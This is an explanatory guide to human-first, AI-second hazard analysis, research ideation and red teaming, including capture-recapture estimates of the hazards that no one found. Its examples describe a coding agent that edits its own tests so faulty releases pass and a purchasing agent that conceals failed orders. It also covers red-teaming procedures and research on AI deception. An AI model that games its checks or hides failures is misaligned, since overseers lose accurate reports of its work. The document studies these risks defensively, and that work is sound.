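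**Blind lists.** Six control actions and four types of unsafe action make 24 boxes. The analysts spend their first 15 minutes without the worksheet, so that they can note hazards that fit none of its boxes. They then have 45 minutes for the boxes, a little under two minutes each. Each analyst starts at a different control action, because otherwise all four would reach the last rows when they were tired. These are some of their entries for "deploy a release":

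| Type | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent holds back an urgent security fix because an unrelated test fails |
| Given, but harmful | The agent deploys a faulty change that passed only because the agent had edited the test |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deploys code before the database change that the code needs |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops halfway through a gradual release, so two versions write to the same patient records |

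Meanwhile, the operator runs several fresh AI sessions with different starting points. The operator gives most of them the description, the losses and the control structure, but gives one only the description so that it can find controllers the analysts left out.

There is some evidence that an AI can do useful work on a system like this. Tetteh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analyse a tool that reviews code and can block changes. The tool's description didn't mention hidden instructions in submitted code, but the analysis included a requirement that the tool treat every outside change as untrusted data.

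**Exchange.** After the facilitator and operator remove duplicates within each list, the analysts have 44 hazards between them and the AI has 80. Each human entry goes to one analyst who didn't write it, and each AI entry goes to two analysts. Each analyst has 11 human and 40 AI entries to check, which takes about 77 minutes at a minute and a half per entry. They may reject an entry only if they can explain why the hazard couldn't happen in this system. If the two readers of an AI entry disagree, the entry stays on the list until the group discusses it.

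**Second pass.** Reading the merged list usually leaves people with half-formed ideas, so the analysts get another half hour alone. The operator gives the AI the same list and asks what is missing. The facilitator records any hazards added in this pass in a separate column, because by then the people and the AI have seen each other's work.

The blind lists contain 40 hazards from people and 60 from the AI. The facilitator finds 20 hazards on both lists, leaving 80 distinct hazards before the second-pass additions. Of these, 20 came only from people and 40 only from the AI.

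Both lists include the agent editing its own tests. Only the AI listed a rollback that restores the old code but not the database, which the new code has already changed. Only the head of customer support listed a release on the first Monday of the month, when clinics send their reminders and even a ten-minute fault causes hundreds of missed appointments.

### How a study goes wrong

The most likely failure is that the AI fills in the worksheet first and reviewers only edit it. SALUS HAZOP AI, one of the tools that Elhosary and colleagues reviewed, produces a filled-in worksheet for each node, along with past incidents and questions for the team to raise. A team could use the questions and leave the worksheet closed until it has written its own entries.

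*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, which experts then review. The review would take about five hours at a minute and a half per row, while a team that finished in one hour would average about 18 seconds per row.

The finished worksheet may look the same as a careful one. The signs of a problem are in its edit history, where the reviewers changed wording but added few rows, and the rows they added are variations on the AI's entries. Siddique suggests that outside assessors ask which order the team used for each activity, whether anyone has shown that the AI is good enough to go first, and where each safety claim came from. The team can answer the last question only if it recorded the source of every entry during the session.

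Entries can also be so general that they apply to almost any system. For example, "The agent deploys faulty code, causing disruption" is too vague to show what needs to be prevented. A quick check is to replace the system's name with another system's. If the entry still makes sense, someone needs to add the circumstances that make the failure dangerous in the system being studied, or delete the entry.

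A worksheet entry of "not applicable" can hide a gap in the analysis. In the study by Tetteh and colleagues, one model broke off in the middle of eight answers, and the software recorded those boxes as not applicable. The software logged this, but a reader who saw only the worksheet could mistake those entries for considered judgments. Every "not applicable" entry needs a reason that a person has read.

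A worksheet built from a control structure with a missing part still looks complete. A hazard that fits no row is a sign that something is missing. The team should redraw the structure before continuing if several hazards from the analysts' first 15 minutes, or from the AI session that didn't receive the diagram, don't fit any row.

Blind lists don't help if everyone starts from the same false assumption. Before the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, designers and operators believed that a chemical used to warm up the reactor couldn't react with the catalyst. Leveson recounts that tests had once established this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody tested it again. An AI that reads "these two substances do not react" in the description will probably accept it too. An assumption that nobody can date or trace to a test is a warning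 sign.

If an analyst's list shares unusual phrases with the AI's, or gives hazards in the same order, the analyst may have seen the AI's list or asked another chatbot during the blind hour. The hazards are still worth keeping, but the facilitator should no longer count that list as independent.

Finally, an AI system can identify hazards well and still suggest weak safeguards. Lee and colleagues found that the safeguards models suggested were mostly procedures. For the coding agent, these would be entries like "review changes carefully" and "train staff to monitor deployments". Such procedures work only if somebody notices a problem in time, whereas a technical limit that keeps the agent from editing its own tests works even when nobody is watching.

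## Generating alignment research ideas and attack vectors

A set of research ideas, unlike a hazard list, needs only a few good entries. Red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) may need one working attack vector or a complete list, depending on its purpose.

People can also test some of these ideas soon after thinking of them. When a test is easy to run, an AI can try hundreds of ideas, so it hardly matters whether the people's or the AI's came first. But when a test takes months or doesn't exist, people have to choose on first impressions, and they are more likely to lose the ideas they had before reading the AI's.

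### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first large blind comparison of research ideas from experts and a language model. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each had ten days to write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. They chose from seven topics, including factuality, bias and safety. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Software put all the proposals into one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the system had written them.

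The AI's proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts' proposals. This difference held up in three statistical tests. The AI's proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but chance could explain that gap.

The study compared the AI's top-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. For each topic, the AI generated 4,000 ideas, of which only about 200 were not near-copies, and software then picked the most promising. Each expert wrote a single proposal, spending 5.5 hours on average. Most came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The selection may have helped the AI less than this suggests, because the software's rankings agreed with the reviewers' scores only slightly more often than chance.

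The reviewers were also scoring ideas that nobody had yet carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Experts had written 19 of these ideas, and the AI had generated the other 24. The researchers chose their topics but not their ideas, and they couldn't change the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which other researchers reviewed blind.

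| Score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure. The experts' ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall measure and hardly changed on the others. The difference between the two drops is statistically reliable on all four measures, but the experts' final lead isn't reliable on any of them when each project counts once. The AI's early lead therefore disappeared, but it's unclear whether the experts' ideas were better in the end.

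Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments to find out why. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would succeed. Afterwards they could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that they had overlooked on paper. Some AI proposals had been exciting because they called for more work than anyone could afford. In six of the 24 AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which they never had to do with an expert's idea. Leaving out those six projects doesn't change the main result. Differences in effort may also have played a role, since people spent about 113 hours on each expert idea and 94 on each AI idea.

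These experiments didn't vary the order, but they suggest that a researcher who starts with AI ideas may drop a half-formed idea of their own for a polished AI proposal that only looks better. The evidence is especially thin for alignment, because only six of the 43 projects were about safety and all of them concerned prompting. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model.

### The kinds of idea a model tends to have

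Newer models still seem to favour certain kinds of research idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each paper, gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea.

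A need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12% of the published papers, but 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 5% of the papers and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers, which encouraged them to propose connections. The human ideas had also been through months of work and peer review, while the models answered a single prompt.

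Even so, the study's categories are useful for planning a human round. Besides disconnected literature, they include contradictory results, missing explanations, missing evidence, methods that nobody has tried outside a narrow setting, risks of failure and shortages of resources. Suppose our four engineers want to study whether the purchasing agent conceals failed orders. An AI might suggest combining an existing honesty test with an existing log monitor. An engineer who works with the agent may have noticed that it reports failed orders for stationery but not for spare parts, and may want to know why. That observation isn't in any paper, so the AI can't start from it unless somebody writes it down.

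### When software can score the idea

AI has outperformed experienced researchers on several alignment problems where software can score an idea within about an hour. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, receive a score and post the result for the others to build on.

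Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes methods that work on only some benchmarks. If a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%.

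For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each, and could use AI to find papers and write up their ideas but not to think of them. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%.

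The agents had a large advantage because they could test and revise their ideas, while the researchers submitted theirs without seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, so it includes some luck. On the four failures where at least one human idea worked without damaging the model's other abilities, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. If they tried 150 methods at a steady pace over 48 hours, they needed about 27 tested methods to beat the best of about four untested human ideas. This suggests that the agents won by testing and revising, and that their first ideas were no better than the researchers'.

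An earlier project had a similar result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents scored 0.97, where 1 means the strong model performs as well as one trained on correct answers. This took 800 hours of agents' time and cost about $18,000.

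### What this implies for a human-first round

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The experiment shows only that one more human suggestion added little once the agents had the literature and a score to guide them. It can't show that people needn't write anything first, as the paper points out, because agents in both sets of runs began with the same survey of published research, most of which people had presumably written. The agents were also free to abandon the researcher's idea after a fair try.

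A narrow search also does less harm when methods can be scored. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods relied on the same basic technique, yet the scores kept rising. In two extra runs, a judge accepted only methods it rated as novel. The winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier ones, but in a broader test of behaviour one did much better and the other did worse.

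Open-ended questions, such as which alignment failures nobody has thought to measure, have no such score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner name unknown and rare failures as a limit of their approach, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which automated research could produce a convincing but wrong argument that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. Checking for this takes effort, and *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated alignment projects at Arcadia Impact, stresses the need for tools that let people inspect the research and judge whether its results are useful.

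For a measurable problem, people can spend their first round deciding what to measure and leave most of the search for methods to the AI. The success of these agents doesn't justify skipping the human round for an open-ended problem. A day of writing is short compared with the months a group may spend on the idea it chooses.

### When a survey of known ideas should come first

The one good reason to read AI output early in research is to avoid repeating what others have done. In the 2024 comparison by Si and colleagues, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as evidence that a proposal wasn't new. Since carrying out an idea took about 103 hours, spending an hour reading a survey of earlier work saves time on average if it has at least a 1% chance of preventing one repeat.

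The agents that worked on alignment failures seem to have benefited from a survey too. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once.

A survey can also cause fixation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute the agents' convergence on one technique to the dominant literature, and people who read the same survey may converge as well. It seems sensible for people to spend half an hour writing down their first thoughts before they open the survey, unless they are new to the field and have little to write. The survey should probably cover only what others tried, what they found and where their attempts failed, because ending it with the AI's suggestions for future research would turn the exercise into AI-first idea generation.

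### A procedure for research ideas

The engineers' project on concealed orders could start with a measurable question, such as how to train the agent to report failed orders, since the order log shows which orders failed. It could also start with an open-ended question, such as why the agent conceals some failures and not others.

For the measurable question, the engineers spend half a day writing the test before any AI starts. They define concealment, collect examples of concealment and of honest mistakes, and list the abilities that a fix must not damage. They also set aside some cases that the AI will never see. Each engineer then spends an hour writing down possible fixes. The AI can start its own search as soon as the test is final, as long as the engineers don't look at its results during that hour. The engineers then add their ideas to the queue and use the test results to choose among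 all the fixes.

The open-ended question needs more time. The experts in the 2024 study spent 5.5 hours each, and most of their ideas were middling by their own standards, so an afternoon is probably too short. This schedule, which no study has tested, spreads about a day and a half of each person's work over ten days.

| When | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, first half hour | Write alone: the question, odd things they have noticed and any first ideas | Prepares a survey of known work, which stays closed |
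| Day 1, next hour | Read the survey and check the papers that matter most | Answers factual questions about the papers |
| Days 2 to 8, about six hours in total | Write at least three proposals each, with different kinds of motivation | Writes its own proposals, which nobody opens |
| Day 9, two hours | Save their proposals, then read one another's and the AI's | Searches for earlier work that matches each proposal |
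| Day 10, two hours | Revise alone and add new proposals | Estimates the time and money each proposal needs |

Each proposal should include the quickest experiment that could prove it wrong. In the execution study, each idea took around 100 hours before reviewers could see its faults. If a two-day trial can expose the same faults, the group has time to try several human and AI ideas instead of picking the one that reads best. On day 10, people should also check the AI's cost estimates, since AI proposals in that study often relied on evaluations that were too expensive to run.

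### What human and automated red teaming each find

Red teaming also provides quick tests, and comparisons by number of successes usually favour automation. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches had higher success rates than manual ones on most challenges, although people sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports a test on a live university network. The best AI agent found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals, though AI agents raised more false alarms.

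A high success rate doesn't mean wide coverage. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that every benchmark fixes the harms, attack types and settings in advance. Automation searches that set faster than people do, but benchmark results can't show whether the set matches the harms that happen after release. For example, if every test of the purchasing agent involves large suppliers who write formal English, even a perfect score is little evidence of how it treats a family firm that writes in Portuguese.

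The best figures on overlap come from ordinary network security, not from tests of AI systems. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people each had eight hours to look for weaknesses in identical copies of a network. Half could use an AI agent, and the researchers also ran the same agent once on its own. Together, the participants and the agent running alone found 128 distinct weaknesses.

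| Who searched | Distinct findings | Share of the 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people with AI | 104 | 81% |
| 20 people without AI | 62 | 48% |
| The AI alone, one run | 22 | 17% |

The two groups of people had 46 findings in common. The group without AI also found 16 that the AI-assisted group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical in severity. The AI working alone found 8 that none of the 40 people reported, a figure calculated by subtraction. A company that relied on only one of these sources would have missed weaknesses that another found.

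The 16 findings don't prove that AI made people overlook things, because a second group of 20 people with AI would probably also have found something new. But the people with AI did show signs of convergence. They had 2.7 times as many findings each as people without it, but as a group they had only 1.7 times as many distinct ones. Longer lists overlap more, which explains part of the gap. Yu and colleagues also observed that people using the same AI tended to follow similar paths.

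All 20 participants with AI access gave the AI the whole task at the start, so the study compares something close to AI-first work with work done without AI. No group searched alone first and then used the AI.

### Studies that combine people and AI

Other recent studies combine human and automated testing of AI systems, mostly with people going first. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) used AI to expand test sets that people had written for image generators. The expanded sets were about as effective as the originals and increased geographic and demographic coverage about twentyfold. This is a good use of AI after a human round, but testing for the same kind of failure in more places doesn't reveal proportionally more kinds of failure.

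In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 professionals who evaluate AI systems worked by hand for ten minutes, then spent ten minutes with an AI tool based on preset risk categories and half an hour with one that used personas they had written. All of them said the persona tool suggested directions they wouldn't have thought of. But everyone followed the same order, so the study can't show whether that order was a good one. One participant wished the risk categories had been available during the manual part. Neutral category names might therefore be useful from the start, as guide words are in a HAZOP.

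None of these studies varied whether people or AI generated ideas first. The case for having people write first in red teaming rests on the experiments with other tasks and on the evidence that people and AI find partly different things.

The instructions for an exercise may matter as much as whether humans or the AI generate ideas first. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. If an AI writes the instructions, it has already influenced the human round, even if nobody has seen the AI's list of failures.

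### A procedure for attack vectors

If the engineers only need to prove that the purchasing agent is unsafe to release, the AI can start immediately and people can join whenever they like. One confirmed failure is enough proof, so lost ideas matter only if the search finds none.

A team that wants to find every kind of failure should write down its own ideas before seeing the AI's. Red-teaming exercises have lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, according to Feffer and colleagues, and there is no good evidence on the best length. The exercise below takes four hours. Everyone works on a test copy of the agent that can't spend real money or contact real suppliers.

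1. For the first 45 minutes, the AI is off. Each engineer writes down who uses the agent or depends on it, what it must never do, and where outsiders' words can reach it. The group then agrees on what counts as a failure. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from the research centre CSET, notes that this judgment is often subjective and still needs people who know the field.
2. For the next 90 minutes, the engineers work alone. They list kinds of failure for 20 minutes before they test any, because a promising first test can take up the rest of the session. The AI starts at the same moment on its own copy, with the same description and the same definition of failure, and nobody opens its results.
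3. The engineers take 30 minutes to confirm the AI's findings and sort everything by what went wrong and who would be harmed. Fifty differently worded cases of one weakness count as one kind. They mark each kind as found by people, by the AI or by both.
4. For 45 minutes, the AI takes the kinds that only people found and tries them with other languages, regions and types of supplier. The engineers take the kinds that only the AI found and look for other parts of the system with the same weakness.
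5. The engineers spend the last 30 minutes working alone again, starting with the users and outsiders from step 1 for whom nobody has found a failure yet.

A survey of known failures can save time here too. If the company has tested earlier versions of the agent, the AI can rerun those tests the night before. The engineers should see the results after they spend their first 20 minutes listing ideas and before they start testing. By then their own ideas are on paper, and the results can keep them from spending the next 70 minutes confirming failures the company already knows about.

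## Merging the lists and estimating what is missing

When people and an AI work separately, a team can lose much of the benefit when it combines their lists. In the study of the clinics' coding agent, the analysts' blind list had 40 hazards and the AI's had 60, with 20 on both. Keeping only the hazards on both lists would discard 60 of the 80 distinct hazards. Having the AI rewrite everything as a single document might keep the hazards but would lose the record of who found each one, which the team needs to estimate how many hazards nobody found.

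### Recording and merging

The facilitator numbers every entry and records its original wording, its author, when it was written and what the author had already seen. For AI entries, the facilitator lists the specific model and session as the author.

| Entry | Author | Stage | Had seen | Same hazard as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17. The agent edits a test so that its faulty change passes | Developer | Blind | Description, control structure | 63 |
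| 63. The agent weakens a failing test instead of fixing the code | AI, session 4 | Blind | Description, control structure | 17 |
| 71. A rollback restores the old code but not the database | AI, session 2 | Blind | Description, control structure | – |
| 94. A failed release on the first Monday of the month triggers that rollback while reminders are going out | Night engineer | Second pass | Merged list | – |

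The last column links duplicates instead of deleting them, so anyone can later count the overlap or undo a bad merge. If it's unclear whether two entries are duplicates, they should stay separate, because an extra entry does less harm than a lost hazard.

Raters should then see the entries in random order without the authors' names. Fan and colleagues found that people followed suggestions more closely when they knew an AI had written them, and raters could similarly favor an entry they knew came from the most senior engineer. Length and style can still reveal the source, so a person should shorten the longer entries rather than have an AI reword them.

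Nobody may drop an entry without explaining why the hazard can't happen. This rule matters most for hazards that only one person or one AI session found. "Unlikely" isn't a reason to drop an entry, because likelihood belongs in the rating. The facilitator keeps dropped entries in the file with the reasons, since an incident may later prove a reason wrong.

A hazard team should keep an entry unless someone gives a reason to drop it, but research ideas need a different rule. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. Expert reviewers working blind gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in none of those papers. The reviewers were predicting success, so they may have undervalued some unfamiliar ideas. Still, an idea that only the AI had is probably more often a weak direction than a missed opportunity,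 so a research group can reasonably drop it unless someone gives a reason to keep it.

### A second pass with questions

In the second pass, people read the merged list and then write alone. Some of the new hazards they add combine existing entries. Entry 94, for example, joins the AI's rollback hazard with the busy Monday that only the head of customer support had listed. The team leaves entries from this pass out of its estimate of what is missing.

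The AI can take part in this pass by asking questions, making suggestions or rewriting people's entries. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) compared these roles in an experiment with 486 people in Britain, who had to find a new use for a car feature such as a camera or a speaker. In three of the groups, people wrote a first idea without help. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the idea in one group, suggested alternatives and improvements in another, and asked questions to help the person develop it in the third. A fourth group could chat with the model however they liked, and a fifth had no AI.

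Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the final ideas. Diversity is the average distance between an idea's embedding and the centre of the other ideas in its group. Ownership is how strongly people felt the idea was theirs, out of 7.

| AI's role | Quality | Diversity | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
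| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |

Only questions and rewriting reliably raised quality. Rewriting made ideas more alike, moving them 0.09 closer to the centre of the group's first ideas, while questions moved them 0.07 further away. In a sample of 20 conversations from each group, 90% of the people whose ideas the AI rewrote accepted the new version without developing it, while everyone in the question group developed their idea substantially or added something new.

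The questions may not fully explain that group's results, because its AI also supplied facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields. One participant began with car cameras for video calls and moved on to detecting threats after the AI mentioned that the cameras work in the dark.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 640 people who proposed products for students. Questions and rewriting both raised quality by about half a standard deviation, and suggestions again made no reliable difference. But this time, suggestions and questions both kept ideas more varied than rewriting did, suggestions by the wider margin. The finding that rewriting narrows ideas therefore held up when the AI rewrote an idea in one step, but the finding that suggestions narrow them did not.

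(The paper also says that one-step rewriting led to higher purchase intent. Its figures show the reverse, 2.24 for rewritten ideas and 2.34 for ideas from people without AI.)

Each participant submitted one idea, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions help people find more hazards. Questions still suit a second pass well, because they can direct analysts to a neglected part of the system without giving them an entry to copy. The operator could tell the AI to read the merged list and ask about the parts of the system it barely covers, without naming a hazard. For the coding agent, the AI might ask what a receptionist sees while a release is half finished, or who would notice a fault on a Sunday. Any hazards the AI adds in this pass should stay hidden from the analysts until they have finished writing.

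### Who should rank the merged list

A hazard team has to decide which entries to deal with first, and a research group has to decide which ideas to pursue. Groups choose badly when they rank ideas in open discussion, so they may be drawn to having an AI rank them instead.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of that for alignment research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing them with a partner. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, an AI has to predict which one a particular researcher preferred. In every pair, that researcher's scores after discussion were at least two points apart, and the researcher was strongly confident about both.

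The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Guessing could easily have produced any of the other models' scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

The 77% estimate comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner, so it isn't the accuracy of one researcher making a quick judgment. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, its author accepts that it is fairer to compare models with pairs of researchers who have talked. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

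Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both percentages come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is the comparison a research group usually has to make. One cause seems to be that models favour the proposal that answers the question most directly, even when instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, though 18 pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

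Other studies give further reasons not to let an AI do the ranking:

- *rTaste* (2026) found that research agents were worse at judging their own proposed experiments than at proposing them. The model that wrote a list is therefore a poor choice to rank it.
- Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, found that when models chose different research directions from a paper's authors, some of those preferences were common to several models. Three AI judges who agree may therefore share a bias.
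- Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points in the work by Baig and colleagues. A team that wants an AI's opinion anyway should ask for it in both orders.

Some evidence favors AI judgment. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' taste in experiments with that of human experts. But *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the benchmark may measure experimental design rather than taste, and that some of its content may have leaked to the model. An AI that plans experiments well once people have chosen the question may still be bad at choosing the question itself.

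People should therefore rank the list, but they also need a good procedure. In the *TASTE* data, discussion didn't raise agreement overall (53% before, 49% after). Agreement rose only when researchers were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. In the recordings, 23% of disagreements came from expecting different results from a technique, 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% from one person misreading the proposal.

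For research ideas, each person should score the proposals privately, state how confident they are, discuss the differences with one other person and then score again privately. The group can act on large gaps between proposals' scores when people are confident in them, but it should treat other gaps as ties and break them with a small trial rather than a longer meeting. An AI can help by finding earlier work before the scoring, since 9% of the disagreements arose because one researcher didn't know of it.

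The people who know the system should rate each hazard's severity privately. Sorting hazards by their highest rating is safer than sorting by the average, because the one analyst who calls a hazard deadly may be the only one who understands it.

### Estimating the hazards nobody found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish. This method is called capture-recapture. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect the same document, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

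Two blind hazard lists work like the two catches. The AI found 20 of the analysts' 40 hazards, or half. If it is equally good at finding all the other hazards, its 60 are half of the total, which must then be 120. In general, with n<sub>1</sub> hazards on one list, n<sub>2</sub> on the other and m on both:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 60}{20} = 120$$

The merged list has 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 hazards, so about 40 of an estimated 120 are missing. Multiplying the 20 hazards that only the analysts found by the 40 that only the AI found, then dividing by the 20 that both found, also gives 40.

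The estimate is rough even if every assumption holds. Chapman's standard correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 118. The usual 95% range is about 90 to 146, so about 10 to 66 hazards could be missing.

The estimate also depends on which entries the facilitator counts as duplicates. If the facilitator links five more pairs as the same hazard, the overlap rises to 25, the estimated total falls to 96 and 21 hazards seem to be missing. With five fewer pairs, the estimated total is 160 and 75 seem to be missing. The facilitator should therefore settle the duplicates before anyone calculates the estimate.

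False entries raise the estimate. If 10 of the hazards that only the AI listed can't happen, removing them leaves 50 on its list and lowers the estimated total to 100. The estimate should include only entries that have been checked and found possible.

### Why the lists must be independent

The calculation assumes that a hazard's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Suppose the analysts had seen the AI's list before writing theirs and had copied enough from it to raise the overlap from 20 to 30, with the lists still at 40 and 60 entries.

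| | Blind lists | Analysts saw the AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 20 | 30 |
| Distinct hazards found | 80 | 70 |
| Estimated total | 120 | 80 |
| Apparently missing | 40 | 10 |

The second team found ten fewer hazards in the same system, yet its list looks 88% complete, compared with 67% for the first team's. The estimate is higher only because copying made the lists agree more. A team that worked AI-first therefore can't use this method, because it would badly overestimate how complete its list is.

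An informed AI run causes the opposite error because the AI avoids hazards that people have already listed. If the AI's 60 hazards included only 2 of the analysts' 40, the formula would give a total of 1,200.

Keeping the lists apart doesn't make them fully independent, because some hazards are obvious to everyone. Suppose the coding agent really has 160 hazards, of which 40 are obvious and 120 obscure. The analysts find half of the obvious hazards and a sixth of the obscure ones, while the AI finds three quarters of the obvious hazards and a quarter of the obscure ones.

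| | Obvious | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Found by analysts | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by the AI | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found by both | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 120 | 120 |

The counts in the last column are the same as before, so the formula again gives 120. But 80 hazards are missing, twice as many as that estimate implies. The obvious hazards create most of the overlap and make both lists look more thorough than they are. Applying the formula separately to the obvious and obscure hazards gives the right answer, but a team can't easily tell afterwards which were obvious. It can try estimating each part of the system separately, although an estimate based on an overlap of five hazards is very unreliable.

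The estimate can also be too high. This happens when people mostly find hazards that involve clinics and the AI mostly finds ones that involve code, because the lists then overlap less than independent lists would.

### What tests in software inspection found

Researchers have compared such estimates with the known number of faults in inspected documents. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates, which they attribute to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet.

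Merging the four analysts' lists into one before comparing it with the AI's leaves only two "inspectors". It's better to keep the analysts' lists separate, which makes five with the AI's. The AI's sessions should count as one list, because they draw on the same knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends a method called the jackknife, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. Its simplest version uses S, the number of distinct hazards, f<sub>1</sub>, the number that appear on exactly one list, and k, the number of lists:

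$$\text{estimated total} = S + f_1 \times \frac{k-1}{k}$$

If 16 of the 20 hazards that only people found were each listed by just one analyst, adding the 40 that only the AI found makes f<sub>1</sub> 56, and the estimate is 80 + 56 × 4/5, or about 125. The estimate rises with f<sub>1</sub> because many hazards on only one list suggest that many more are on none. This version treats all the lists as equally thorough, which is doubtful when the AI's is much longer than any analyst's, so 125 shouldn't be read as confirming the earlier 120.

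A company that has run many studies may want to use the errors in its earlier estimates to correct new ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Wohlin and colleagues found that a correction based on experience improved the estimates, while *A Comprehensive Evaluation* adjusted for errors in past inspections and found that this had limits both in theory and in the data. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* also warns that occasional estimates are far too high or too low.

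Many tests use faults that researchers planted. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* instead used mistakes that students had made in requirements documents for their own projects. Estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

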